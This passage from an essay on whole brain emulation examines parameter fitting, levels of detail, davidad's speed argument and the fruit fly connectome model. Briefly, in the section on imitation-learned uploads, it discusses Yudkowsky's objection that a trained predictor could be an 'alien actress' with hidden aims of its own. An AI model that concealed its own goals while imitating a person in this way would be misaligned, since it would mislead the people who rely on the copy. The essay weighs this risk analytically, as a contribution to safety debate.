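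The number of unknown parameters makes this harder. At the meeting described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Randall Koene of the Carboncopies foundation spoke about the need to limit cumulative errors and overcome a combinatorial explosion in parameter estimation. If each parameter could take ten values, six parameters would allow a million combinations, and a brain has vastly more parameters. More than one combination is therefore likely to fit the same recordings, as fitted models of real neural circuits show.

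### Whether errors would change values or break the mind

Errors in the fitted parts might not produce a competent upload with different values. Human values depend on many mechanisms working together, and a random fault in them seems more likely to cause confusion than a new moral outlook. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, imagines an upload stored as a file that nobody can interpret. If someone changed random bits of the file, he writes, "it mostly just breaks". Testers would notice a broken upload and throw it away. Sandberg makes a related point in the dialogue with davidad. He says that human minds usually fail in recognisably human ways, and contrasts them with "humanish" systems, which look and behave like people but work differently. He thinks that copying the brain's structure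 is a good reason to expect the human kind of failure.

Nobody has tested this intuition on an upload, and it applies to random errors, while an emulation's errors will often be systematic. Suppose a decision depends on the average activity of 10,000 neurons, and the model gets each one wrong by about 10 per cent, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average is off by only about 0.1 per cent. But if the model makes every neuron 10 per cent too excitable, the average is off by 10 per cent. A missing neuromodulator causes a systematic error because one chemical affects many cells at once. So does a slightly wrong plasticity rule applied to every synapse of a given type.

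Systematic errors don't have to make a mind incoherent either. An exhausted or badly frightened person can hold a sensible conversation and still make choices she would not make when rested and calm. The reckless upload in the worked example would seem healthy in an interview.

Two projects proposed at the 2023 workshop could provide some evidence. Both involve removing information from an artificial neural network, to mimic what a brain scan misses, and then trying to restore what the network could do. Because the researchers would have the intact network, they would know what the restored one should do in every case. One team wanted about six months and $50,000. The other team's milestones, according to Foresight Institute, included deliberately degrading a network's performance and possibly restoring it. Restoring performance would not be enough to show that the repaired network generalizes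 like the original, since it could regain its score and still respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. The researchers would also need to compare the two networks on inputs unlike any used in the repair.

### Errors that nobody selected

The comparison with machine learning may be unfair to emulations in another way. Training searches through an enormous number of networks for one that scores well, so the network it finds may score well by using a shortcut, as the CoinRun agent did. Nobody leaves chemistry out of an emulation to improve its score. If technicians scanned the doctor's brain, ran the model without adjusting anything and found that it talked and reasoned like her, the most likely explanation would be that the scan had captured most of what makes her talk and reason that way. The emulation's answers would therefore be much stronger evidence than the same answers from a network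 trained to produce them.

This is right, but it applies only to an emulation that works the first time. If the first version babbles, its makers will change something and try again, and after a few hundred rounds they will have selected for good scores too. In the dialogue, Sandberg worries about endless "parameter-fiddling", in which very good fits conceal bad models because biological systems are so flexible. The constant 1.6 in the worked example is a small case of this. Makers could limit the damage by recording every adjustment and setting aside some tests that they never adjust to, but those tests would catch only errors that show up in the kinds of situation the makers had thought to include.

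Makers who understand the brain better are more likely to recognise an important omission. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that makers won't need to understand the whole system, and that a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change should be enough. Byrnes disagrees, pointing out that until a simulation agrees with the data, its makers have a bad model and no idea how to fix it. Even once it agrees, they can't tell whether the agreement is close enough unless they know what the simulated part is supposed to do. He would rather work out the brain's learning algorithms first and then fill them with one person's values from a scan. Someone who knew what stress was for would at least know to look for the missing term. Byrnes acknowledges that people who understood an upload this well could also modify it dangerously, for example by giving it ten times as much cortex.

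### From mostly measured to wholly fitted

Existing proposals differ greatly in how much they would measure and how much they would fit to data. Davidad's plan relies mostly on measurement. It would label many kinds of protein in the membranes of an entire brain and learn only the step from proteins to activity, using pieces of tissue small enough to record completely. The strategy of Zanichelli and colleagues starts with small animals and relies more on fitting, because it carries a learned rule from one species to another.

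Mitelut's talk *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading* proposes building emulations from large sets of behavioural and neural recordings, which might take less time than recording every neuron in an animal while it behaves naturally. A related idea in the dialogue with davidad is to train a very large network to predict neural activity the way language models predict text. Lisa Thiergart, another participant, doubted that this would be safe. She thought training might produce a system whose inputs and outputs looked right but which worked differently from a brain internally and behaved unpredictably in new situations. With a true emulation, she noted, people could at least look to the many living humans for an idea of how it would turn out.

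"Lo-fi uploading" relies more on fitting. It skips most of the neuroscience and trains a network on a subject's recorded inputs and outputs. A group at the 2023 workshop proposed trying it on a mouse. According to Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4*, the group included Jacob Cannell, the writer known as Gwern and the philosopher Robert Long. They would record the mouse's whole life on video and audio, build a virtual copy of its surroundings, and train an artificial network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like the real one. A connectome scan would provide extra constraints and a check.

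A member of the group wrote in a comment under Byrnes's post that the virtual world would have to be differentiable, meaning that the training program could calculate how each small change to the network would alter the mouse's movements. Once that worked, the team could train a second network to predict the first network's parameters from a brain scan. The commenter defends the method by arguing that a large and informative record of what a system does indirectly encodes the structure that produced it, so training can recover "some subset" of that structure. His example is networks trained on captioned pictures, which in his view have partly absorbed the visual systems of the people who wrote the captions.

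The argument depends on which subset training recovers. A record of a mouse's life will contain plenty of running, eating and sniffing, so it should constrain whatever produces those behaviors fairly well. If the mouse met an owl only once, the record contains one example of how it behaves when terrified. The proposers planned to compare their model with a two-year-old mouse on new tasks, which would be a real test of generalization, and they estimated the cost at around $10 million. For a person, the same method would require recording most of her life, and the new tasks that matter most would include some that nobody could ethically stage.

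### Learning an upload by imitation

An emulation fitted entirely to records of a person, like the diary model, needs no brain scan. One commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* reports that he and some friends are making approximate copies of this kind, which they call sideloads, by giving a language model a very long prompt about the person. He says the results are surprisingly good. The post's author replies that fine-tuning a large general-purpose model is unlikely to produce an emulation that generalizes properly, and that prompting one is worse.

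The post proposes a more careful kind of imitation learning, which trains a network to predict a person's recorded actions in many circumstances. The hope is that the network will end up simulating the person, but the post takes seriously an objection from Yudkowsky. He compares the network to an alien actress, who must be smarter than the person to predict everything they will say, and who may be nothing like them inside.

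The objection rests on the difference between producing an answer and predicting one. Suppose the doctor writes a short note explaining why she gave the ventilator to the man. A perfect simulation of her could write a plausible note in a single run. But it could run a thousand times without producing her exact note, so comparing its notes with hers would be a poor test of its accuracy. To train the network, its makers need the probability it assigned to her actual words, given the circumstances. Computing that probability is harder than being the doctor. Training therefore rewards abilities she doesn't have, and could produce a very capable predictor with aims of its own instead of a copy of her.

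The author thinks the argument is sound but that it suggests a solution. If the information the network received completely determined the doctor's next action, one run of a simulation would be enough to predict it, and the actress would have no advantage. So the post recommends giving the network detailed recordings from the person's brain along with the circumstances, which it calls "biometric feature conditioning". At first this makes the task too easy, because the network can look up a decision her brain has already made. The makers therefore supply older and older recordings as training goes on, until the network has to work out the decision itself.

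This might remove much of the uncertainty. When people reverse their own moral judgements from one week to the next, part of the cause is presumably a mood or passing thought that a good enough recording could pick up. But recordings that show single spikes cover only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a human brain, so the doctor's actions would still be far from determined. The author adds that the network must also not need to predict the outside world. If the doctor's next remark depends on what a patient is about to say, the network has to model the patient too. The author thinks avoiding this would require a very carefully constructed environment and doesn't know how hard that would be.

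Good enough recordings would remove one reason for the network to differ from the doctor, but many different networks could still predict her equally well over the tested range. The author accepts that imitation with very large networks isn't safe by default, but regards generalization as a fairly conventional machine-learning problem that better theory should help to solve. A commenter replies that it has been a notorious problem for years and that he has heard of little progress. The experiment with 278 models suggests the commenter has a point, since the scores engineers usually watch did not indicate which models would generalize.

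The post also advises training the network from scratch, so that it probably won't start out much smarter than the person if the other precautions fail. It does not discuss the drawback of giving up what a pretrained model has already learned. The digital twins described earlier came close to people's own consistency after only 500 questions each because the underlying language model had already learned about people in general. A network trained from scratch on the doctor alone would have to learn language, medicine and ethics from recordings of one life. Those recordings would mostly show her ordinary rounds, with few of the rare emergencies in which her values would matter most.

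## Whether fine detail can be dropped at some level

All the proposals for uploads, including davidad's map of membrane proteins, leave out most of what a brain physically contains, such as individual water molecules. These omissions do no harm if the brain has scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, simple summaries can replace everything without changing behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a key assumption of brain emulation and accept that emulation would be infeasible if someone showed it to be false.

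Scale separation can arise when the large and small processes in a system differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed. In a laser, vast numbers of atoms interact with light, but a physicist can predict how the beam grows and decays from large-scale quantities alone. The computer emulators mentioned earlier rely on the same kind of separation when they ignore the electronics. In turbulent water, however, small eddies keep affecting the large ones, so nobody can predict the large flow exactly without simulating the small eddies too.

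It isn't obvious whether a brain emulation can leave out fine detail. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so tiny disturbances can sometimes grow. They still think it plausible that detail could be dropped below one of several levels. An emulation might replace the chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule for its effects on signals and synaptic strengths, or it might track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that an emulation could model whole columns of about a hundred neurons instead of the neurons themselves.

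More exactly, a level of detail is adequate for a set of situations S if an emulation at that level, with all its parameters measured correctly, satisfies D(x) ≤ N(x) + ε for every x in S, where D is the measure from earlier. A level might therefore be adequate for walking across a room but not for deciding who gets a ventilator.

### The ladder of levels

Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels of detail, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. From level 4 on, each level keeps what the previous one had and adds more detail.

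| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions as modules, and the links between them |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Adds the firing of each neuron and changing synaptic states |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, currents, voltages and states of modulation |
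| 6. Metabolome | Adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites (the small molecules of cell chemistry) |
| 7. Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Adds how proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Adds where they sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | Adds the position and random behaviour of each molecule |
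| 11. Quantum | Adds quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Moving down the ladder to finer detail takes more computing power but less understanding, because scientists know far more about how molecules move than about what a brain region computes. In an informal poll at the workshop, most people put the necessary level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about higher-level models, and two thought the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. Fiala expected that capturing one individual's brain would take at least level 4, and probably level 6 or below. The doctor's missing stress term would have no natural place in a level 4 model, because states of modulation are included only from level 5.

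The same roadmap has a separate scale for success. It starts with a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them. The next level is a functional emulation, which produces activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep. A species-generic emulation has the full range of human behaviour and learning, and an individual emulation has activity characteristic of one particular brain. The last three levels are emulations that can fill the person's social role, have the person's conscious states, or count as the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave these aside.

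None of these criteria requires an emulation to share the original's values in new situations. An individual emulation has to resemble its original more closely than it resembles any other brain, and keep most of the original's memories and skills. An upload of the doctor could do both and still take patients off ventilators when she would not. Even the test for filling her social role, whether people who know her can tell the two apart, covers only the situations they happen to try. A cut-off that is good enough for "individual emulation" could be too coarse to preserve how a person's values generalize, which is what interests people worried about AI.

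Carboncopies says that how much resolution the data need depends on the purpose of the emulation. In MIRI's interview *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), Koene complains that the workshop's white paper concentrated on collecting structural data and did not address system identification, the problem of working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. He thinks this problem is fundamental to any question about levels of detail, because people who address it have to say what would count as a satisfactory emulation.

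### Hanson's argument from evolution

In *The Age of Em*, quoted in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect that fine detail can be dropped at some level. The brain's main job is to turn incoming signals into changes of state and outgoing signals, and evolution made it do this robustly and efficiently. So the physical variables that carry signals should be fairly isolated from the many more that don't. Hanson thinks artificial ears and eyes confirm this, since they work without copying everything in the organs they replace. Cells are small and have limited complexity, so people should eventually understand how each type handles signals. Emulating all the cells would then emulate the brain. He allows up to a millennium for this.

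Hanson's argument is convincing about accidental disturbances. An animal whose decisions changed whenever a cell in its brain repaired its membrane would not have done well. But natural selection would not have favored isolating signals from chemistry that adjusts them usefully, and a frightened animal may benefit if one chemical, such as norepinephrine, makes millions of neurons more responsive at once. Hanson could reply that such a chemical is itself a signal, and his argument does include "signal-relevant states". In that case his argument is a reason to think that some detail can be dropped, but we can't tell from it whether norepinephrine can.

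Artificial ears are also weaker evidence about values than about hearing, because the person wearing one still has her own brain, which can learn to interpret the new signals and determines how she responds to them.

### davidad's argument from speed

Davidad's argument, which he sets out in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, tries to say where the boundary is.

1. People react quickly.
2. A reaction passes through many neurons, so each neuron must respond faster still.
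3. In so short a time, chemicals cannot diffuse far. They can only cross the tiny gap at a synapse.
4. So any processing that isn't synaptic must be electrical.
5. Electrical signalling needs a difference in voltage, and tissue can have one only across a membrane.
6. So all the information processing in cognition depends on what happens in membranes and synapses.

If this is right, an upload can omit the networks that regulate genes, the chemical marks on DNA and the protein tubes that stiffen cells. But Davidad rejects the view that the shapes and connections of neurons are enough, because it treats membranes as if they were made of a uniform "membraneium". Proteins in the membrane convert neurotransmitters into electrical signals and shape each spike, and he bets that at least dozens of kinds behave differently. His cut-off is therefore nearer level 5 than level 4.

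The third step is sound for fast reactions because diffusion time grows with the square of the distance. A molecule that crosses a 20-nanometre gap in a millionth of a second takes about a second to drift 20 micrometres, a thousand times as far. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which a single release of dopamine is detectable up to 20 micrometres away. Dopamine that takes about a second to arrive is too slow to help someone catch a falling cup, but fast enough to affect a doctor who spends ten minutes deciding about a ventilator.

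However, the argument's first step covers only quick reactions, while its conclusion covers all of cognition. One commenter on the dialogue objects that most of what people care about takes more than five minutes and may need changes that aren't electrical. Another points out that some learning in the worm takes hours and happens in protein circuits inside single neurons. In the dialogue, Thiergart said that glia affect how fast neurons conduct signals, so the speed argument doesn't necessarily exclude them. Davidad agreed that he had seemed to endorse too strong a version of the argument. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that neural membrane proteins would be an obstacle to the project and about a 30 per cent chance that glia would, and added that glia probably compute with their own membrane proteins.

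The commenters also discussed an example that separates fast thinking from slow. Suppose someone uploads an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist just before the exam, and the upload's synapses can't change. One participant's intuition was that it would score about as well as the medallist. Another agreed that this was possible, but thought the medallist had done most of the relevant thinking during weeks of study beforehand. An upload of the doctor with the same limitation might answer today's ventilator case just as she would, but be unable to learn anything from the bad winter. Davidad accepts the limitation, saying that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. So even if his argument succeeds, it supports only an upload that makes each choice with the right probability on the day of the scan, not one whose values change as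 the original's would.

### Byrnes's reply and his alternative

Hanson's and davidad's approaches save effort only if the brain has far fewer kinds of parts than kinds of function. Byrnes suspects that the number of low-level things someone must characterise separately, such as types of neuron, is about equal to the number of functional components in the brain's algorithms. People who want to upload without understanding the brain may imagine that the first number is much smaller, as when a few kinds of brick make many kinds of building. Byrnes mentions the synaptic triad, an arrangement in the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) where three neurons meet at a synapse instead of two, and one of them sends its output through branches that usually receive input. He suspects there are many more such oddities.

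Byrnes also thinks M is at most a few thousand, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes and those genes have to build the rest of the body too. That limit seems to apply to low-level parts as well, since the same genes make them. But genes can combine to make many cell types. The roadmap cites an estimate of up to 10,000 types of neuron, although scientists had named only about thirty. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested a few hundred. If the estimate of 10,000 is right, N could easily exceed M.

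His earlier objection, that nobody can judge whether a model is close enough without knowing what the modelled part is for, would hold even if N were small. Suppose a substitute for one type of neuron fires 3 per cent too rarely when a certain chemical is present. The error may vanish if the neuron belongs to a circuit that corrects its own rhythm, but it could change whom the doctor treats if the neuron helps set how heavily she weighs harm. Most of Byrnes's eight examples, from learned taste aversions to the daily clocks in astrocytes, are meant to show that such details affect behaviour.

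Byrnes's alternative, understanding the brain's algorithms first, would still start with a map of a human connectome, and researchers would go back for any data the scan lacked. Without reverse engineering, the code would list billions of numbered neurons, each with its properties and connections. In his version, it would look like a complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning algorithms and variables called things like "value function". The scan would supply the learned content, which he describes as huge, illegible tables of numbers holding one person's experiences, beliefs and desires.

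A readable program would make an omission like the missing stress term easier to spot, but its algorithms would come from a theory of human brains in general. Any quirk in how the doctor's brain works, as opposed to what she has learned, would therefore be lost unless the theory had a parameter for it.

Byrnes is more concerned about the risk of dangerous modification mentioned earlier. For safety, he would prefer an unreadable file that could only run one person, who was kind and clever. A readable upload is the easiest kind to check for its original's values, but those values are also the easiest to replace. Someone could, for example, replace its innate drives with a single drive to maximise a share price. A secret project with good controls might not do this, but he expects that people would try all sorts of experiments if the results were published. He guesses that uploads would exist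 without other brain-like AI for a couple of years at most.

### Slow variables that set fast ones

The gap in the speed argument is easier to see with two kinds of variable. Let x stand for the fast ones, such as voltages, and let m be a slow one, such as the level of some protein that makes neurons more or less excitable. Roughly,

dx/dt = f(x, m, I) and dm/dt = s × g(x, m),

where I is the input from the senses and s is a very small number. Over a few seconds m hardly moves, so a modeller can treat it as a constant. But m still appears in f. Its slowness is a reason to hold it fixed, and not a reason to think it has no effect.

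This differs from the laser and the computer, where the modeller discards small, fast processes because their effects average out. Davidad discards slow processes, whose effects don't average out during a conversation but bias every thought in it slightly in the same direction.

The doctor in the earlier example approves an operation if 2 × gain − w × harm is positive, and on the day of the scan her weight on harm, w, is 1.6. Over the bad winter it drifts towards 2.4, closing about 63 per cent of the remaining gap every 30 days, while her upload's w stays at 1.6 permanently. At the scan, both give an operation with a gain of 3 and a harm of 3 a score of 1.2 and approve it. An hour later, her w has risen by about 0.001, too little for any interview to detect. After 21 days it passes 2, and she begins to refuse the operation. After 60 days, her w is about 2.29 and her score is about −0.9, while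 the upload's score is still 1.2.

Sandberg and Bostrom report that chemical processes inside neurons take anywhere from less than a millisecond to weeks, so a level of detail that is sufficient for emulating an hour can be insufficient for a month. They make a similar point about the birth of new neurons, which takes more than a week to matter, so an emulation could probably leave it out if it only had to be faithful for a few days.

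Measuring m only at the moment of the scan may be enough for an upload that runs for an afternoon, particularly if, as davidad's view suggests, slow chemistry acts mainly by changing the proteins in membranes, which his scan would record. Sandberg and Bostrom think a scan might lose some quantities, such as neuromodulators in transit, but that the likely result is amnesia for the period just before it. They note that people have recovered with their identities intact from coma and from cold-water near-drownings in which brain activity stopped. However, a revived patient still has the cells that restore her normal chemistry, and an upload without a model of those cells would have to use whatever level its makers chose.

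A variable that changes slowly during testing might also change quickly under other conditions. A shock might move it within minutes, and a few hours of calm questioning would not reveal this.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum is more pessimistic. In *Everything and More* (2022), he argues that differences below the level of the neuron affect moods and motives, so someone who thinks that minds depend only on functional organisation should look for that organisation below the neuron. The lower it is, the more we would have to understand and upload, which undermines the main attraction of emulation. The added detail could still be manageable, because there are many levels between whole neurons and individual molecules. According to the roadmap, there are more than 200 known neuromodulators, and recording their concentrations region by region would take far less data than recording the position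 of every molecule.

### Replacing one neuron at a time

Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* popularised gradual uploading, the neuron-by-neuron replacement mentioned earlier. If each substitute does exactly what the old cell would have done in all circumstances, the person's choices never change, and her values are intact at the end. In the case considered here, the substitutes are slightly simplified.

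Surgeons replace the doctor's neurons one at a time, and after each replacement they ask her to choose between the mother and the childless man. At first she chooses the man 90 per cent of the time. Suppose each replacement lowers that probability by five parts in a trillion. The surgeons would have to ask her more than 10²¹ times to detect one such change, so they never find a difference from the previous day. After 86 billion replacements, the probability has fallen by 0.43, and she chooses the mother slightly more often than the man. With the noise floor of 0.18 and the tolerance of 0.05 used earlier, she stopped matching her original a little over halfway through the replacements.

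The figures are invented, and they assume systematic errors, like those a missing neuromodulator would cause, because random errors would mostly cancel. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a related worry about identity. They suggest that gradual replacement could lead from one person to a clearly different one, like the series of small physical changes that the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined.

The surgeons could detect more changes by comparing her answers with those from the first day instead of the day before, and by testing her in emergencies as well as on quiet afternoons. Even then, her remaining biological neurons may make up for what the substitutes lack for a while, because they still respond to norepinephrine and can still learn. Near the end, too few are left to compensate, and her choices under stress could change quickly after years of seeming normal. A trial that replaced a tenth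 of the neurons and found her judgement unchanged would therefore be poor evidence about an upload, in which every neuron is a substitute from the start.

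## Spiking networks built from a wiring diagram

Most people at the 2007 Oxford workshop thought an emulation would need at least the detail of a spiking neural network, which is level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. Modellers have now built a spiking network from the map of a fruit fly's whole brain, which gives some evidence about how much of an animal's behaviour its wiring determines.

### One equation for every neuron

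A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a neuron reduced to one changing number, its voltage. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and between spikes it leaks back towards a resting value. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The cell's shape and its many kinds of ion channel do not appear. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for the fly:

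dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ.

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from recent incoming spikes. The voltage decays toward V_rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, and g decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts. The voltage then returns to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

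The connectome comes in when one neuron fires and another receives the spike. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the receiving neuron's g jumps by

w = (number of synapses between them) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts.

The map supplies the number of synapses. The sign is plus if the sending neuron excites its targets and minus if it inhibits them. It comes from software that predicts each neuron's neurotransmitter from the electron microscope images.

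According to the equations, a spike arriving through a single synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts, and the voltage must rise by 7 millivolts for the neuron to fire. A spike arriving through 100 synapses raises it by about 4.3 millivolts, so the neuron fires only if another spike arrives before that rise has leaked away. A single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses.

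All 127,400 neurons in the model have the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants, which the modellers took from earlier experiments and models. These are not measured parameters in the sense used so far, because nobody measured them in this fly's brain, but nobody fitted them to its behaviour either. The connectome could not have supplied them because, as Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, it omits synaptic delays and the electrical properties of neurons.

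### A fly brain with one fitted number

The 0.275 millivolts is the only value Shiu and colleagues fitted. They chose it so that when the model's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, so its activity is a sign that the fly is trying to eat. They fitted the model only to this one fact about feeding, so the rest of its behaviour is prediction.

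To test whether the wiring mattered, the researchers randomly shuffled the connection weights while preserving their overall distribution. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real weights, but in 1 of 100 with shuffled weights.

They then compared the model with live flies. They used optogenetics to switch one type of neuron on or off and watched whether the proboscis moved, and used calcium imaging to see whether a neuron responded to a taste. Earlier work had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, as expected, and eight activated MN9. The model also predicted that flies need six types of neuron to drink water. When the researchers silenced each type in thirsty flies, five of the six made a difference.

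The model's most interesting prediction was how a fly responds to two conflicting tastes. Taste neurons called Ir94e respond to low concentrations of salt, among other things, and earlier researchers had suggested that they attract the fly. In the model, Ir94e neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to stop it when the sugar signal was strong. When the researchers activated these neurons with light in live flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar water, but they still responded to strong sugar water. Activating bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both. This may be as close as a fly comes to weighing a benefit against a drawback, and the model correctly predicted the outcome before anyone had tested it.

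That success depended on treating glutamate, which can either excite or inhibit neurons in flies, as inhibitory throughout. When the modellers made it excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding in the model. The fitted constant mattered much less. Lowering it by 30 per cent reduced the model's overall accuracy from 91 to 85 per cent, and raising it by 30 per cent reduced accuracy to 88 per cent.

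Grooming was a more independent check because the researchers had not tuned any part of the model to it. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to a neuron called aBN1, which makes the fly clean its antennae. One group makes 103 synapses on aBN1 and the other makes 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and calcium imaging confirmed this, although the wiring map alone would probably suggest that both groups do. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three lets the second group activate it. Nobody had tried this in a live fly when the paper appeared.

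### What the accuracy figure counts

The 91 per cent figure covers 164 predictions that the researchers could check, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether silencing it reduces feeding. More than half came from a single screen, in which they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched for movement of the rostrum, the segment that MN9 lifts.

| | Rostrum moved in live flies | Rostrum did not move |
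|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types moved the rostrum, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right 87 per cent of the time. Shiu and colleagues note this imbalance and report that, without the screen, accuracy on the remaining predictions is 84 per cent. When Eon Systems announced its virtual fly, it wrote that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy" (according to Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*), which matches the figure for the screen alone.

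An accuracy of 84 per cent is still impressive for a model with one fitted number, but the predictions are coarse. Shiu and colleagues think the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right, and they rely on broad differences, such as MN9 being less active when there is more bitterness. They also chose circuits that other experimenters had already studied closely and that have clear inputs and outputs.

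The model's misses seem to come from what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent unless something excites them, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect. In live flies, a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, perhaps by silencing a second inhibitory cell that normally suppresses feeding. The model cannot reproduce this. Another type, Usnea, seems to work by releasing a neuropeptide, and the model omits signalling that happens outside the wiring.

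The tests also cannot show that the model responds as the fly it was based on would have, which matters more for uploads than for neuroscience. The connectome came from one female fly, which died when technicians preserved her brain, and researchers checked the model's predictions on other flies. A good score therefore suggests that the model responds as fruit flies generally do. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success separates this kind of species-generic emulation from the emulation of an individual.

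### Flies that walk and play video games

In March 2026 Eon Systems, whose head of engineering is Philip Shiu, connected the model to a virtual body. The company's video shows the fly following taste cues towards slices of banana, stopping to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches and tastes into activity in the model's sensory neurons, runs the brain, and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and the company compares the few it uses to a steering wheel and accelerator.

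Separate programs, already trained to imitate real flies, control the legs. Eon's engineers chose by hand how much a given firing rate should turn the fly or speed it up. They also included a model of the fly's visual system, but call its activity "decorative" for now because it has little effect on what the fly does. They say that hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, and that the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

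So the brain model affects when the fly turns, grooms or eats, while the walking comes from the trained programs. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus said that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Shiu partly agreed and said "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name than "upload".

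In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a virtual fly body a worm's brain to test how well a trained controller can hide a mismatch between brain and body. They simulated the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* and randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons. They trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces in the fly's six legs, rewarding it for copying the movements of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the connectome served only as a source of varied activity and that a randomly connected network could have done as well, though they did not test one. eLife's editors judged the evidence for the basic point solid but asked for more extensive analysis.

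More demonstrations followed the release of the male fly connectome on 3 September. According to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), programmers soon had simulated fly brains playing Doom, moving through Minecraft and steering Mario repeatedly into walls. In the Doom project, damage to the player stimulates two dopamine cells so that the network might learn to avoid damage. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose source he could trace did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of a simulated fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said that it was overtrained on one track and didn't generalize to others. Other projects put a very flexible trained controller on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself by training, and Mineault considers the fly's wiring irrelevant in those. He writes that getting a complete loop to work in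 an intact connectome is still a research problem.

A human upload would also need something to connect its motor neurons to a voice. If its makers trained that part on recordings of the doctor, her turns of phrase and bedside manner could come from it rather than the simulated brain. Colleagues who talked to the upload might then be testing that part more than the brain. The makers could shuffle the simulated brain's wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did, and check whether the upload still sounded like her.

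### The same activity from different circuits

Even without a trained controller, the wiring can fail to determine a circuit's behaviour because of degeneracy, meaning that different sets of parameters can produce the same activity. In the fly model's equations, for example, two neurons can have identical connections but different parameters. Neuron A has synapses of the usual strength and a threshold 7 millivolts above rest, while neuron B has synapses twice as strong and a threshold 14 millivolts above rest. Given the same incoming spikes, both fire at exactly the same moments, so neither a connectome nor a recording of their spikes can distinguish them.

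Suppose that fright releases a chemical that holds both neurons 5 millivolts above their usual resting voltage. Neuron A is then 2 millivolts short of firing, and neuron B is 9 millivolts short. Without the chemical, a single spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses to fire either neuron. With it, neuron A needs only about 46 synapses and neuron B about 104.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, found extensive degeneracy in a model of the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in turn. The circuit is part of the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and neuron properties. Widely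 different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms, which suggested to them that individual animals might differ considerably too. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of simulated pyloric circuits selected to have the same order of bursts and similar timing. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

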